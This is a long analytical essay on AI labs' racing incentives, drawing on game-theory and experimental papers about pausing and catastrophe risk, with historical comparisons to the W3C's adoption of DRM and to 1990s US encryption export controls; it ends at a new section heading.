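At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get (recounted by the economists Fudenberg and Koh in *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). If both men meant what they said, two rivals could both want a joint pause and still not pause.

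In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when rival firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to increase their capability at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

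The simplest version has a constant hazard λ above the threshold. Let both firms start level with each other and exactly on it. If they pace, meaning that they advance together at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) and they run no risk. With future profits discounted at rate *r*, each firm's prospects are worth, per unit of current profit,

1 ÷ [*r* − *g*(α − β)].

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them at any moment. That has the same effect on their value as adding λ to the discount rate:

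1 ÷ [*r* + λ − (α − β)].

Pacing is worth at least as much when the expression it divides by is no larger, that is, when *r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* + λ − (α − β). This simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow from 1 to *g*. If α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5. With a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.40 to each firm and racing is worth 1 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 0.345, so both would earn about 16% more by pacing.

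This compares what the firms get if they act alike, but neither can choose for both, so the comparison doesn't by itself tell us what they will do. When they slow together, each loses some growth but gains from its rival's slowdown. A firm that slows while its rival races loses the full (1 − *g*)α, here 1, and gains nothing from its rival. Since 1 is more than the hazard of 0.9 it could avoid, it does better to race as well. There are therefore two cutoffs, which divide the possible hazards into three regions. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone.

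| Hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

When the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective" hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. The firms in their model care only about profit, and would find pacing easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

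Faster safety research also helps. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper cutoff would fall from 1 to 0.8, and permanent racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9. This is the model's best support for a developer staying at the frontier to do safety research, although *g* is fixed in the model, so no firm's work can change it.

A developer's own restraint matters most in the middle region. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a firm with a small lead, exactly on the threshold, at an effective hazard of 0.9. If it slows until its rival catches up and the rival keeps racing, its prospects are worth 0.3396, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. So it should not slow down against a rival that always races, although doing so would reduce the value of its prospects by only 1.5%. With the same numbers, the slowdown would be worth about 0.370 if the rival responded by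 pacing. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance of that response. The 17% figure follows from their example but is not in their paper.

The danger depends only on the more capable firm, so a firm that is level or behind can't reduce it by slowing down unless its rival slows too. Two firms can also keep each other pacing by threatening to race for ever if either stops pacing. A developer can't make that threat if it has left the frontier or promised never to race. This favours staying at the frontier, provided that the developer's restraint depends on what its rivals do.

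In their July paper, however, Fudenberg and Koh find that two competing firms never stop earlier than a firm without a competitor would. A departure that left only one firm at the frontier might therefore do more good than any threat.

### What rivals can see of each other

Companies usually have stronger AI models in-house than the ones they sell. In one version of the September model, a firm's rival sees the firm's new AI model only after a fixed lag *L*. The firm can race unseen for that long and build up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it keeps even if its rival starts racing once it finds out. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more tempting. Whatever the lag, pacing fails at low hazards and survives at high ones. At hazards in between, it survives only if the lag is short enough.

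With the numbers used above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts the longest tolerable lag, in arbitrary units of time, at about 0.61 when the hazard is 0.9 but only 0.09 when it is 0.6. Firms facing a smaller danger can therefore tolerate much less secrecy. Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release, so a developer that admits them makes its promise to pace easier to believe.

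In the July paper's model, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, more openness doesn't always help. Detecting a rival's stop slightly faster can make the outcome worse, even if much faster detection improves it, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. This makes Zarkesh's complaint that Anthropic's staff have an incentive to distrust OpenAI more serious, since distrust alone can keep a race going.

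Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams in their model know each other's capabilities, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. But the teams can't respond to each other's actions, so they can't use the information to enforce restraint.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In Tan's model, even a very large danger doesn't stop a race. If the rival is going to deploy its AI anyway, a firm that waits faces the same danger and gives up its chance of winning, so the danger doesn't affect its decision. One developer's restraint would then achieve nothing, and Tan looks instead to legal liability and to sharing the winner's prize. This result assumes that waiting neither reduces the danger nor changes what the rival does, which a developer that hopes to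 influence the race would dispute.

### Three labs and a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race among three labs. The race covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, chooses how much to use for making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Otherwise, they compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning it.

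The labs race because each ignores the risk it imposes on the other two by speeding up, and because speeding up improves its own chance at the prize at the others' expense. In the baseline case, they devote half their computing power to capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would devote 0.06% of their computing power to that research, finish in 69 months and run a 6% risk.

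Many of these numbers are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that chose the figures by judgment. Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months, that the prize makes up half the industry's value and that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research. Gan then adjusted the advantage of a head start until the labs in the model chose to use that much. The speed of the race is therefore an input, and the model estimates how much other arrangements, including restraint by one lab, would change it.

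| Restrained lab's capability research | Rivals' response | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A lab that almost stops its capability research alone achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that the same rule would achieve if it bound all three labs, since its two rivals still race each other. This still cuts the risk by 18 percentage points, which is a lot if human survival is at stake. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 about safety audits, would not change the labs' reasons to race.

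If the third lab leaves instead, the model's period lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53%, slightly lower than the 57% when that lab stays and nearly stops. This assumes that nobody replaces the lab that left or hires its staff. The lower risk is also partly due to Gan's choice to divide the same total hazard among however many labs there are, which makes each of two labs bear more of the danger it creates.

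A separate model, in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), supports a similar conclusion about the number of firms. In the model, dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race to build human-level AI even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. A safety-focused developer that enters the race therefore has to make up for the shift its own entry causes.

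### How much influence would pay for a month?

A developer's influence has to do enough good to make up for the speed its presence adds. Gan doesn't address how much good is enough. The following arithmetic uses the paper's figures but is not in the paper.

Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff period gives a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A risk of 75% corresponds to *H* ≈ 1.39. At racing speed, one more month of delay lowers *H* by about 0.083. A developer whose presence brings the end of the period forward by a month therefore adds about 0.083, which raises the risk from 75% to 77%. To break even, its influence must remove as much as it added:

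0.083 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 6% of the hazard.

Three months would require about 18%. Only counterfactual influence counts towards these figures.

| Assumption | Hazard per month | Total hazard | Cut needed per month of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.083 | 1.39 | 6% |
| Risk at racing speed is 25%, not 75% | 0.017 | 0.29 | 6% |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months, not 18 | 0.104 | 1.39 | 7.5% |
| Takeoff lasts 9 months | 0.046 | 1.39 | 3% |
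| Safety knowledge doesn't grow with time | Below zero | – | None |

The proportion hardly changes with the overall risk, because the risk that a month adds scales with the total. Someone who thinks the risk is 25% therefore faces about the same standard as someone who thinks it is 75%, as long as both measure influence as a share of the risk. The commenter Ryan's guess that a well-run year of delay might halve a 40% risk gives a similar figure, about 5% of the risk per month.

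The standard depends much more on what a month of delay achieves. Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. In a short takeoff, each month of exposure is more dangerous, so hurrying does less net harm. (In the nine-month case, the labs in Gan's model would not settle at the speed used here, so the 3% is only a guide.) If researchers learned nothing with time, delay would only prolong the exposure, and a developer that sped things up would reduce the risk.

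A 6% cut in the hazard looks achievable. If all three labs doubled their safety spending from 5% to 10% of computing power, the risk in the model would fall to 67.5%, even though the labs would respond by racing faster. That is a 19% cut in the hazard, enough to make up for about three lost months. If a developer really caused such a change and its participation had lost the world only one month, the benefit would outweigh the harm several times over.

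But the developer's presence may have added more risk than that. In the same model, a third lab that joins two others shortens the takeoff by almost ten months and raises the risk from 53% to 75%. It would have to cut the hazard by about 45% to offset its own arrival. If all three labs raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall to 53.6%, about the same as with two labs. A fourth lab would raise the risk from 75% to 81% and would have to cut the hazard by about 17% to offset that. A fifth would add no risk, because the other four would already be racing as fast as they could. So whether the developer's presence lowers the risk overall depends more on what the race would have looked like without it than on the figures in the table.

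### What people did in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired online participants, who each played a company developing a technology. Each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The unsafe option also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2. But winners who had used the unsafe option might lose everything. Their risk was the share of rounds they had chosen it, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

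The main analysis covered 338 of the 471 recruits. They played in 172 pairs and made 2,888 decisions after the opening round. They chose the unsafe option 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and players' appetite for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices.

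The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weak. The finding in the title came from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen safely, those who were behind were more likely to switch to the unsafe option than those who were ahead (p = 0.048). The result is no longer statistically significant if the analysis leaves out players' opening-round choices (p = 0.113). In a simpler version that ignores how position and recent choices combine, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option, but the difference was not significant.

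There is better evidence that players followed each other. In that simpler version, the odds of a player choosing the unsafe option were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that this association may not be causal. If it is, restraint can spread as well as recklessness, which is roughly what the race to the top requires. But these players had a few pounds at stake and risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is weak evidence of how companies treat a danger they share.

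### What the models leave out

In these models, companies affect each other only through speed, capability, safety levels and money. They can't persuade rivals or help governments write laws. Employees don't resign in protest, and recruits don't turn down jobs over a company's safety record. The models therefore include the main harm a safety-focused developer may do, which is speeding up the race, but leave out most of the good it hopes to do. They also leave out the harm it may do by making the race respectable or breaking its own promises.

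Persuasion could matter a good deal, even by the models' logic. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard, whereas real companies disagree about it. In the worked example, a firm that believed the hazard was 0.3 would value joint racing at about 0.43 and joint pacing at 0.40, so it would see no point in an agreement. If a rival's research convinced it that the hazard was 0.9, it would want both firms to pace. A developer with good evidence of danger and the credibility to convince competitors could therefore make an agreement possible without slowing down first.

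Norms matter most when the hazard lies between the two cutoffs. Either racing or pacing can last there, because a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A norm of pacing would lead each firm to expect the other to pace. If a respected developer broke the norm, others might start to expect racing. Each would then have good reason to race, even though all of them would have been better off pacing. The model does not determine how such an expectation forms or how many breaches would end it.

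## What did conceding and resigning achieve when the web adopted copy protection?

The long dispute over copy protection for web video offers some evidence of how one respected participant's conduct changes what the others expect. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had built its reputation on defending an open web, but in May 2014 it agreed to support digital rights management (DRM), technology that restricts how people can use media they have paid for. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, fought DRM from inside the W3C. It offered a compromise, lost, and resigned in September 2017.

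### How a browser plays a protected film

Streaming services used to rely on plug-ins, mainly Adobe Flash and Microsoft Silverlight, to stop viewers copying films. In 2012 Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed a replacement called Encrypted Media Extensions (EME). EME is a set of commands that lets a web page work with a content decryption module, a closed program that decrypts the video without giving the viewer access to the keys.

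*Your DRM Can Watch You Too* (Patat, Sabt and Fouque, 2023) describes how a browser plays a copy-protected film. A script on the page requests a particular decryption module, and the browser starts it. The film arrives encrypted, with labels that identify the keys but don't contain them. The browser passes the labels to the module, which generates a licence request. The script forwards this request to a licence server, which sends back the keys and rules for using them, such as when they expire. The module then decrypts the film frame by frame. The browser carries these messages back and forth, but EME doesn't define what is in them or how the module works.

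The module has to be closed, because a viewer who could inspect and change it could also copy the film. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) also makes it illegal to circumvent technology that controls access to copyrighted works, and Europe and Canada have similar laws. A researcher who takes a module apart to look for security flaws may therefore break the law without copying any films. Halpin (2017), in *The Crisis of Standardizing DRM*, explains that the DMCA had an exemption for security testing, but that it protected researchers who reported a flaw to the manufacturer much better than those who published it. If the manufacturer did nothing, users might never learn of the flaw. Halpin, who had resigned from the W3C's staff over EME, knew of no lawsuit involving it, but the worry was that fear of one would keep researchers from examining the modules.

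### Mozilla gives way

By October 2013, Mozilla was looking for a way to accept EME. In *The Bridge of Khazad-DRM*, its co-founder Eich (2013) wrote that denying users Hollywood films was "a good way to lose market share" and would leave Mozilla without a product to pursue its mission with.

When Mozilla (2014) announced the decision, Google and Microsoft were already shipping EME, and plug-ins were being phased out. Netflix alone accounted for a third of North American internet traffic during the evening peak. Mozilla expected many users to switch browsers if Firefox couldn't play films, or played them badly. It had once refused to support a patented video format, and websites had delivered the format to Firefox through plug-ins instead, but that would soon be impossible. Mitchell Baker, Mozilla's chair, admitted in *DRM and the Challenge of Serving Users* (2014) that Mozilla "alone cannot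 change the industry on DRM at this point".

The film studios did not relax their demands, but Mozilla could decide how Firefox would meet them. It chose a module made by Adobe and enclosed it in a sandbox, a container that limits what a program can do. The module could not reach the user's hard drive or the network, and anyone could read the sandbox's code. Copy-protection systems often recognise a device by collecting details about it, but Mozilla's sandbox gave the module a different identifier for each website, which made it harder to track people across sites. Users could also decline to activate the module.

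These protections compromised Mozilla's own principles. Anyone may change Firefox's code and distribute the result, but Adobe's module would not run in a sandbox that differed at all from Mozilla's. A developer who changed the sandbox would lose protected video unless Adobe agreed to support the new version.

When Mozilla gave in, it said it still opposed the restrictions and preferred watermarking, which marks each copy with the buyer's identity and lets people move it between devices. It predicted that watermarking would eventually win. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns against DRM, nevertheless called the decision "shocking".

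Mozilla also hoped that supporting EME would let it "shape the DRM space", but it had little success. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and then the W3C's director, acknowledged in *On EME in HTML5* (2017) that Firefox and Chrome both used sandboxes but that the standard did not define how well a sandbox had to protect the user. A reader asked in the comments whether Mozilla would be interested in specifying this. A commenter called Anne replied "Of course" and linked to an existing request. Paul Cotton of Microsoft, who chaired the working group, had answered that the request was outside the group's charter. So Mozilla could protect its own users, but its place in the group didn't secure the same guarantee for users of other browsers.

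Even Mozilla's control over Firefox depended on the company that supplied its copy-protection module. In the comments on LWN's *Firefox gets closed-source DRM* (2014), someone writing as a member of Mozilla's team warned that if streaming services did not support Adobe's module, Mozilla might have to use one that was worse for privacy. According to Halpin, Mozilla had replaced Adobe's module with Google's Widevine by 2017. Firefox then relied on its largest competitor to play protected films.

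Firefox's share of the browser market kept falling after 2014. By April 2019, browsers built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome, had roughly 70% of the market, according to the developer Samuel Maddock in *I tried creating a web browser, and Google blocked me*. Mozilla had accepted copy protection to keep its users and the influence that came with them, but it lost many of those users anyway. This doesn't prove that Mozilla chose wrongly, because Firefox might have declined faster if it couldn't play Netflix.

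### The case for a standard

Berners-Lee defended EME by arguing first that the W3C had little power to stop it. If the W3C refused to recommend EME, he wrote, browser makers would develop it elsewhere. If browsers had no DRM, studios would send viewers to apps or sell their own set-top boxes. He thought a browser was a better place for DRM. A phone app can record exactly what people watch, and if they share their calendars or other data with it, it can build a detailed profile of them. A browser can stop the DRM module from reporting this information. People can also link to a film on the web and discuss it there.

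Berners-Lee was largely right about the W3C's power. Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a Recommendation or Web Standard* notes that Chrome, Internet Explorer, Edge, Safari and Firefox all had EME by 2016, well before the W3C approved it. He also openly acknowledged the harm DRM does. It prevents fair use and backup copies, it may leave future generations without a usable copy of a film, and the DMCA puts innocent researchers at risk.

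Berners-Lee's critics answered that approval mattered even if it could not determine whether companies used DRM. One commenter on his post quoted Zak Rogoff, an anti-DRM campaigner, who said that a refusal could weaken DRM "in the court of public opinion" and show its backers that a prominent figure would stand up to them. This argument was about norms, while Berners-Lee had mostly addressed whether the W3C could stop DRM.

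W3C approval also gave companies some protection from one another's patent claims, because W3C members promise to license their patents on a finished standard free of charge. EFF later complained that the W3C had lent EME its patent pool, its staff and its moral authority. The W3C never required the companies to give anything in return for its approval, so nobody found out how much they valued this support.

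### The EFF's offer

The EFF joined the W3C to organise against EME and objected formally in 2013. Once it concluded that the W3C's leaders and largest corporate members were committed to EME, it offered to stop opposing the standard if members signed a covenant modelled on the W3C's patent policy. The covenant would bar members from using anti-circumvention law against anyone who bypassed an implementation of EME, published a version that did not comply with the standard, or disclosed a security flaw. Members could still sue people who had also done something else unlawful, such as infringing copyright.

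The EFF would accept a standard it disliked only in return for protection against what it saw as the worst consequence. The W3C's patent policy was a precedent for the covenant, which left the studios free to pursue pirates.

Accounts differ on how much support the offer had. In *Perspectives on security research, consensus and W3C Process*, the W3C said that an overwhelming majority of participants had rejected it. EFF (2017) objected that nobody had ever asked the full membership, and Halpin also says the W3C never held a formal vote on the covenant. Both accounts could be true if the participants who rejected it were a smaller group than the full membership. Halpin found that browser and DRM companies made up 53% of the EME working group, not counting its invited experts, while civil society groups made up 4%.

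By January 2017, Berners-Lee had asked the W3C's staff to find terms on protecting researchers that both sides could accept, according to a message from Le Hégaret (2017), a W3C manager. Berners-Lee suggested that the covenant failed because EME's backers had too little reason to make concessions for the W3C's approval, and because the companies in the working group were not the ones most likely to sue.

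That June, Joseph Lorenzo Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, proposed a much narrower covenant that would protect only researchers who looked for privacy and security flaws in implementations of W3C standards. Cory Doctorow (2017), who represented the EFF at the W3C, welcomed it as only the second meaningful compromise anyone had offered, but said the EFF couldn't support it because it left out companies that want to build competing products and people who bypass DRM to make films accessible to disabled viewers. Netflix didn't support it either. Its representative, Mark Watson, said a similar proposal from the Russian company Yandex had drawn little interest more than a year earlier.

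On 6 July 2017 the W3C announced that Berners-Lee had approved EME. According to the W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017), he did not think a minority's request for a covenant should block work the members had chartered. The W3C instead recommended that companies not use the DMCA against researchers, and invited them to adopt voluntary guidelines. Halpin says the guidelines had no support among companies, most of which already had their own disclosure policies.

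The EFF then launched the first appeal in the W3C's history. It wanted members to vote on whether to negotiate a covenant before publishing the standard. Mercier (2017) explained for the W3C that members would instead vote to approve or reject the decision to publish, and that a rejection would lead to further talks. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* reports 108 votes for the decision, 57 against and 20 abstentions.

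The EFF's figure of 58.4% in favour includes abstentions in the total (108 of 185). Among members who took a side, 65% backed publication. Only about two-fifths of the W3C's 475 members took part. The vote didn't measure support for a covenant, since a member could have wanted one and still thought it wrong to delay the standard. The W3C published EME on 18 September, and the EFF resigned the same day.

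### What happened to small browsers

The EFF had warned that EME would let established companies shut out new competitors. The W3C replied that recent browsers had managed to support EME with a popular module even when their makers had no part in the working group.

Maddock's experience supports the EFF. He had spent two years on Metastream, an open-source browser that let people in different places watch the same video in sync. It needed Widevine to play films from Netflix or Hulu. Google took four months to answer his application, then rejected it in 2019 because the project was open source. In a later post, *The End of Indie Web Browsers*, Maddock listed three other small projects that had heard nothing from Google. Microsoft's module was available, but it cost $10,000 upfront and 35 cents for each copy sold. Apple didn't appear to license its module to other browser makers.

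Maddock had a grievance, and he listed only projects that ran into trouble. Brave, a small browser company with a well-known founder, eventually got Widevine, after long delays. Still, whether a developer could offer a complete browser now depended partly on a competitor's permission. Under the old system, a browser maker could support a common plug-in interface and let users install Flash themselves.

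The covenant would not have solved Maddock's problem, because it didn't require Google to license Widevine to anyone. It might have protected him from some lawsuits if he had built a way around the module, but he would still have needed the studios to trust his workaround with their keys.

### What Widevine revealed about its users

Berners-Lee had argued that browsers could limit the damage DRM does to privacy. Patat and colleagues tested this by working out what Widevine's messages contained. Most of each licence request was an identifier describing the device. Widevine can encrypt this identifier so that only the licence server can read it, but they found that browsers often left it readable by any website that used EME.

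| System | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Windows and macOS | Encrypted at first, exposed when the licence is renewed | Same as Chrome |
| Linux | Exposed | Exposed |
| Android | Encrypted | Exposed |

On desktop computers the exposure did little harm, because everyone with the same version of the module had the same certificate in their identifier. On Android, each of the 317 physical and 18,101 simulated devices tested had a different identifier. One phone that the researchers followed for two years kept the same identifier throughout. A website could therefore use the identifier to recognise a phone even after the owner had deleted all cookies.

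Firefox thus did worse than Chrome on what Mozilla had promised to protect. Mozilla had designed its safeguards for desktop computers and said in its 2014 announcement that it had no plans yet for Android. When Firefox on Android later began playing protected video, it used the phone's own copy of Widevine, and Mozilla had not switched on the encryption.

But Firefox did ask for permission before a website could use DRM, although it preselected "Allow". Chrome and related browsers let every site use DRM by default. Mozilla also responded quickly when the researchers reported the problem, releasing a fix and paying them a reward. But it couldn't fix the flaw on desktop computers, which was in Widevine itself. The researchers were still discussing that flaw with Google when they published.

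### What happened to the researchers

Patat and colleagues published their findings openly. Delaune, Lallemand and colleagues did the same with a later mathematical study of Widevine's security, *Formal Security Analysis of Widevine through the W3C EME Standard*. The EFF had feared that companies would use the law to silence such work.

Patat and colleagues attribute the earlier lack of public research on Widevine to the DMCA, and say that since 2018 researchers acting in good faith have been free to study DRM and publish flaws. But US officials grant exemptions from section 1201 for only three years at a time, and the exemptions don't allow people to distribute circumvention tools. A covenant would have been permanent and applied in every country, but it would have bound only the companies that signed it.

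Researchers got much of the protection the EFF wanted for them, but from the US government rather than the W3C. The Copyright Office had already said in 2017 that Congress might drop the rule requiring some researchers to seek a company's permission. The EFF's campaign to change the law, which included a lawsuit to overturn section 1201, ran alongside its fight at the W3C and did not depend on its seat there.

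It is harder to say how much research the law prevented before 2018. Patat and colleagues believed theirs was the first study of EME's effects on privacy, although browsers had used the system for about ten years. Fear of the DMCA may explain the delay, but so may the difficulty of the work or a lack of interest.

The W3C has also changed how it settles objections. In 2017 Berners-Lee could overrule them himself, but that power now belongs to a council. The EFF can't claim much credit for this, since the W3C needed a new process once Berners-Lee was no longer director. Halpin had noted in 2017 that the W3C had no plan for Berners-Lee's departure.

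### If they had chosen differently

Mozilla almost certainly couldn't have stopped EME in 2014. Google, Microsoft and Apple had all adopted it, and the W3C's rules required only two working implementations of each feature in a standard. If Mozilla had refused, its users would have lost access to Hollywood films when the plug-ins disappeared, and some would have moved to browsers that ran DRM without asking their permission. Refusing would have been more effective before the other browser makers committed to EME, when streaming services still had to worry about losing Firefox's users.

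A refusal might still have affected how people thought about DRM. The W3C could not have said that every major browser supported EME, and a browser as well known as Firefox would have shown that someone in the industry objected. But most users wanted to watch films and might have concluded only that Firefox was broken.

Mozilla agreed to support EME about two years before the EFF proposed the covenant, so it could no longer offer its support in exchange for protecting researchers. Mozilla's signature on the covenant would have achieved little by itself, since Google and the studios were more likely than Mozilla to sue researchers. But the EFF would have had a stronger case if a browser maker had held out for the same terms.

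The EFF's presence at the W3C made some difference. In *Reflections on the EME debate*, the W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, wrote that the critics had improved the standard's security, privacy and accessibility, though he had an interest in showing that the process worked. The changes that followed the final round of objections mostly clarified existing requirements, for example by gathering the limits on decryption modules into one section. Those limits included a ban on modules contacting the network on their own, but the W3C admitted that it had no technical means of enforcing full protection for users.

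If the EFF had accepted the narrower covenant in June 2017, it probably still would not have gotten a deal, because Netflix had not agreed to the covenant either. But only the companies would then have been refusing, and the W3C would have found it harder to treat the dispute as a failure of both sides to compromise. Doctorow himself said the proposal would materially improve EME. By holding out to protect disabled viewers and new competitors as well, the EFF gave up a small chance of protecting security researchers.

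After the vote, the EFF had less to lose by leaving the W3C, because the standard was finished and the group could continue its lawsuit and lobbying from outside. But it gave up the chance to object to later W3C work on DRM, where its criticism might have had the same modest effect. Its resignation drew some attention to the covenant. According to *EFF Resigns From W3C* (Tsai, 2017), the technology writer John Gruber had defended EME as a practical necessity, but then decided that the DMCA problem was important and was no longer sure what to think of the EFF's departure. The W3C still published the standard, and no browser maker dropped it.

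## What did accepting, refusing and evading weak encryption achieve under export controls?

Mozilla gave way because its competitors already had. In the 1990s, American software companies instead faced pressure from their government, which would not let them sell strong encryption abroad. Netscape and Lotus sold weakened versions to foreign customers. The engineers who write the internet's standards refused to weaken them, and a few programmers made strong encryption available worldwide. The government dropped most of its controls in January 2000, but the weak encryption that companies had written to comply with them was still putting people at risk more than fifteen years later.

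### What a 40-bit key protects

US law treated encryption as a munition because almost all its users had been armies and spies. An exporter needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's eavesdropping service. Approval could take months, and the exporter had to name the final customer, which a company selling through dealers often couldn't do (Diffie and Landau, 2005, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*). Even posting an encryption program on the internet counted as exporting it, according to *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, a history by the think tank New America. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products using approved methods would get quick approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

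A key is the secret number that scrambles and unscrambles a message, and its length is the number of binary digits, or bits, in it. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper can only try keys until one works. There are 2⁴⁰ keys of 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion. There are 2¹²⁸ keys of 128 bits, the length Netscape sold at home, so searching them takes

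2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶

times as much work. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit test message in just under three and a half hours, as Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, announced. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in that time would need far longer for the others.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
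| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 3.5 hours |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 26 years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6,700 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²³ years |

Purpose-built hardware was much faster. In July 1998 the EFF broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

A 40-bit key was still better than no encryption. Diffie and Landau note that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If even a few per cent of the world's messages had carried weak encryption, the NSA would have had trouble sorting them, so it too made a concession in the 1992 deal.

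The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making two versions of a product cost more than making one. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everybody.

### Netscape's two browsers

Netscape sold two versions of its browser, one with 128-bit keys in the United States and Canada and one with 40-bit keys everywhere else. In August 1995 a researcher in France decrypted a message protected by the export version, using 120 workstations and two supercomputers for eight days. Netscape (1996) replied that 40 bits were still "strong enough to protect consumer-level credit-card transactions", and asked its customers to help it lobby against the export controls. By January 1996 a student had broken the 40-bit encryption in under eight days on a single $83,000 computer.

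It's hard to tell how much Netscape gained from selling a weak version abroad. Its chief executive told a Senate committee that foreign customers "will not buy our exportable 40 bit product" (Barksdale (1996), *Testimony of James Barksdale*). But three months later its general counsel told a House committee that the company had offices in more than 15 countries and had grown from 150 employees to nearly 1,500 in sixteen months (Katz (1996), *Prepared Testimony of Roberta R. Katz*). She also expected the controls to cost it tens of millions of dollars in sales that year. Both executives were asking Congress to pass a bill, so they had reason to play up the losses. They were also describing sales lost to the controls, whereas the gain from conceding is the foreign sales Netscape could not have made without a weak version.

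Some of the losses involved particular customers or competitors. Deutsche Telekom wanted Netscape's 128-bit software for a national network of medical records, and Katz said a German company would build the system instead. Another German firm, Brokat, got its start largely because Netscape couldn't give Deutsche Bank the security it wanted. Brokat sold software that added stronger encryption on top of Netscape's weak encryption. In South Africa, Thawte Consulting sold a 128-bit web server called Sioux and used the American rules in its advertising, which asked customers, "Why limit your security?"

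Barksdale told the senators that the threat from Sioux was "in no way hypothetical", because Sioux was an add-on to the Apache web server, which had a larger market share than Netscape, Microsoft and two other rivals combined. But Apache was free American software, and its market share didn't show how many people bought Sioux.

In June 1997 the government let Netscape offer 128-bit encryption abroad for some purposes, according to a company announcement that Glenn (1997) copied to a mailing list in *Netscape, 128-bit export*. Certified banks could run Netscape servers with strong encryption, and a special certificate would switch it on when a customer connected. Foreign customers didn't need to download a new browser. Because Netscape had kept its place on foreign computers for two years with a weak product, it could improve security there as soon as the government relented. This saved time,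 though at first it mainly helped people connecting to their banks.

### Lotus shares the key

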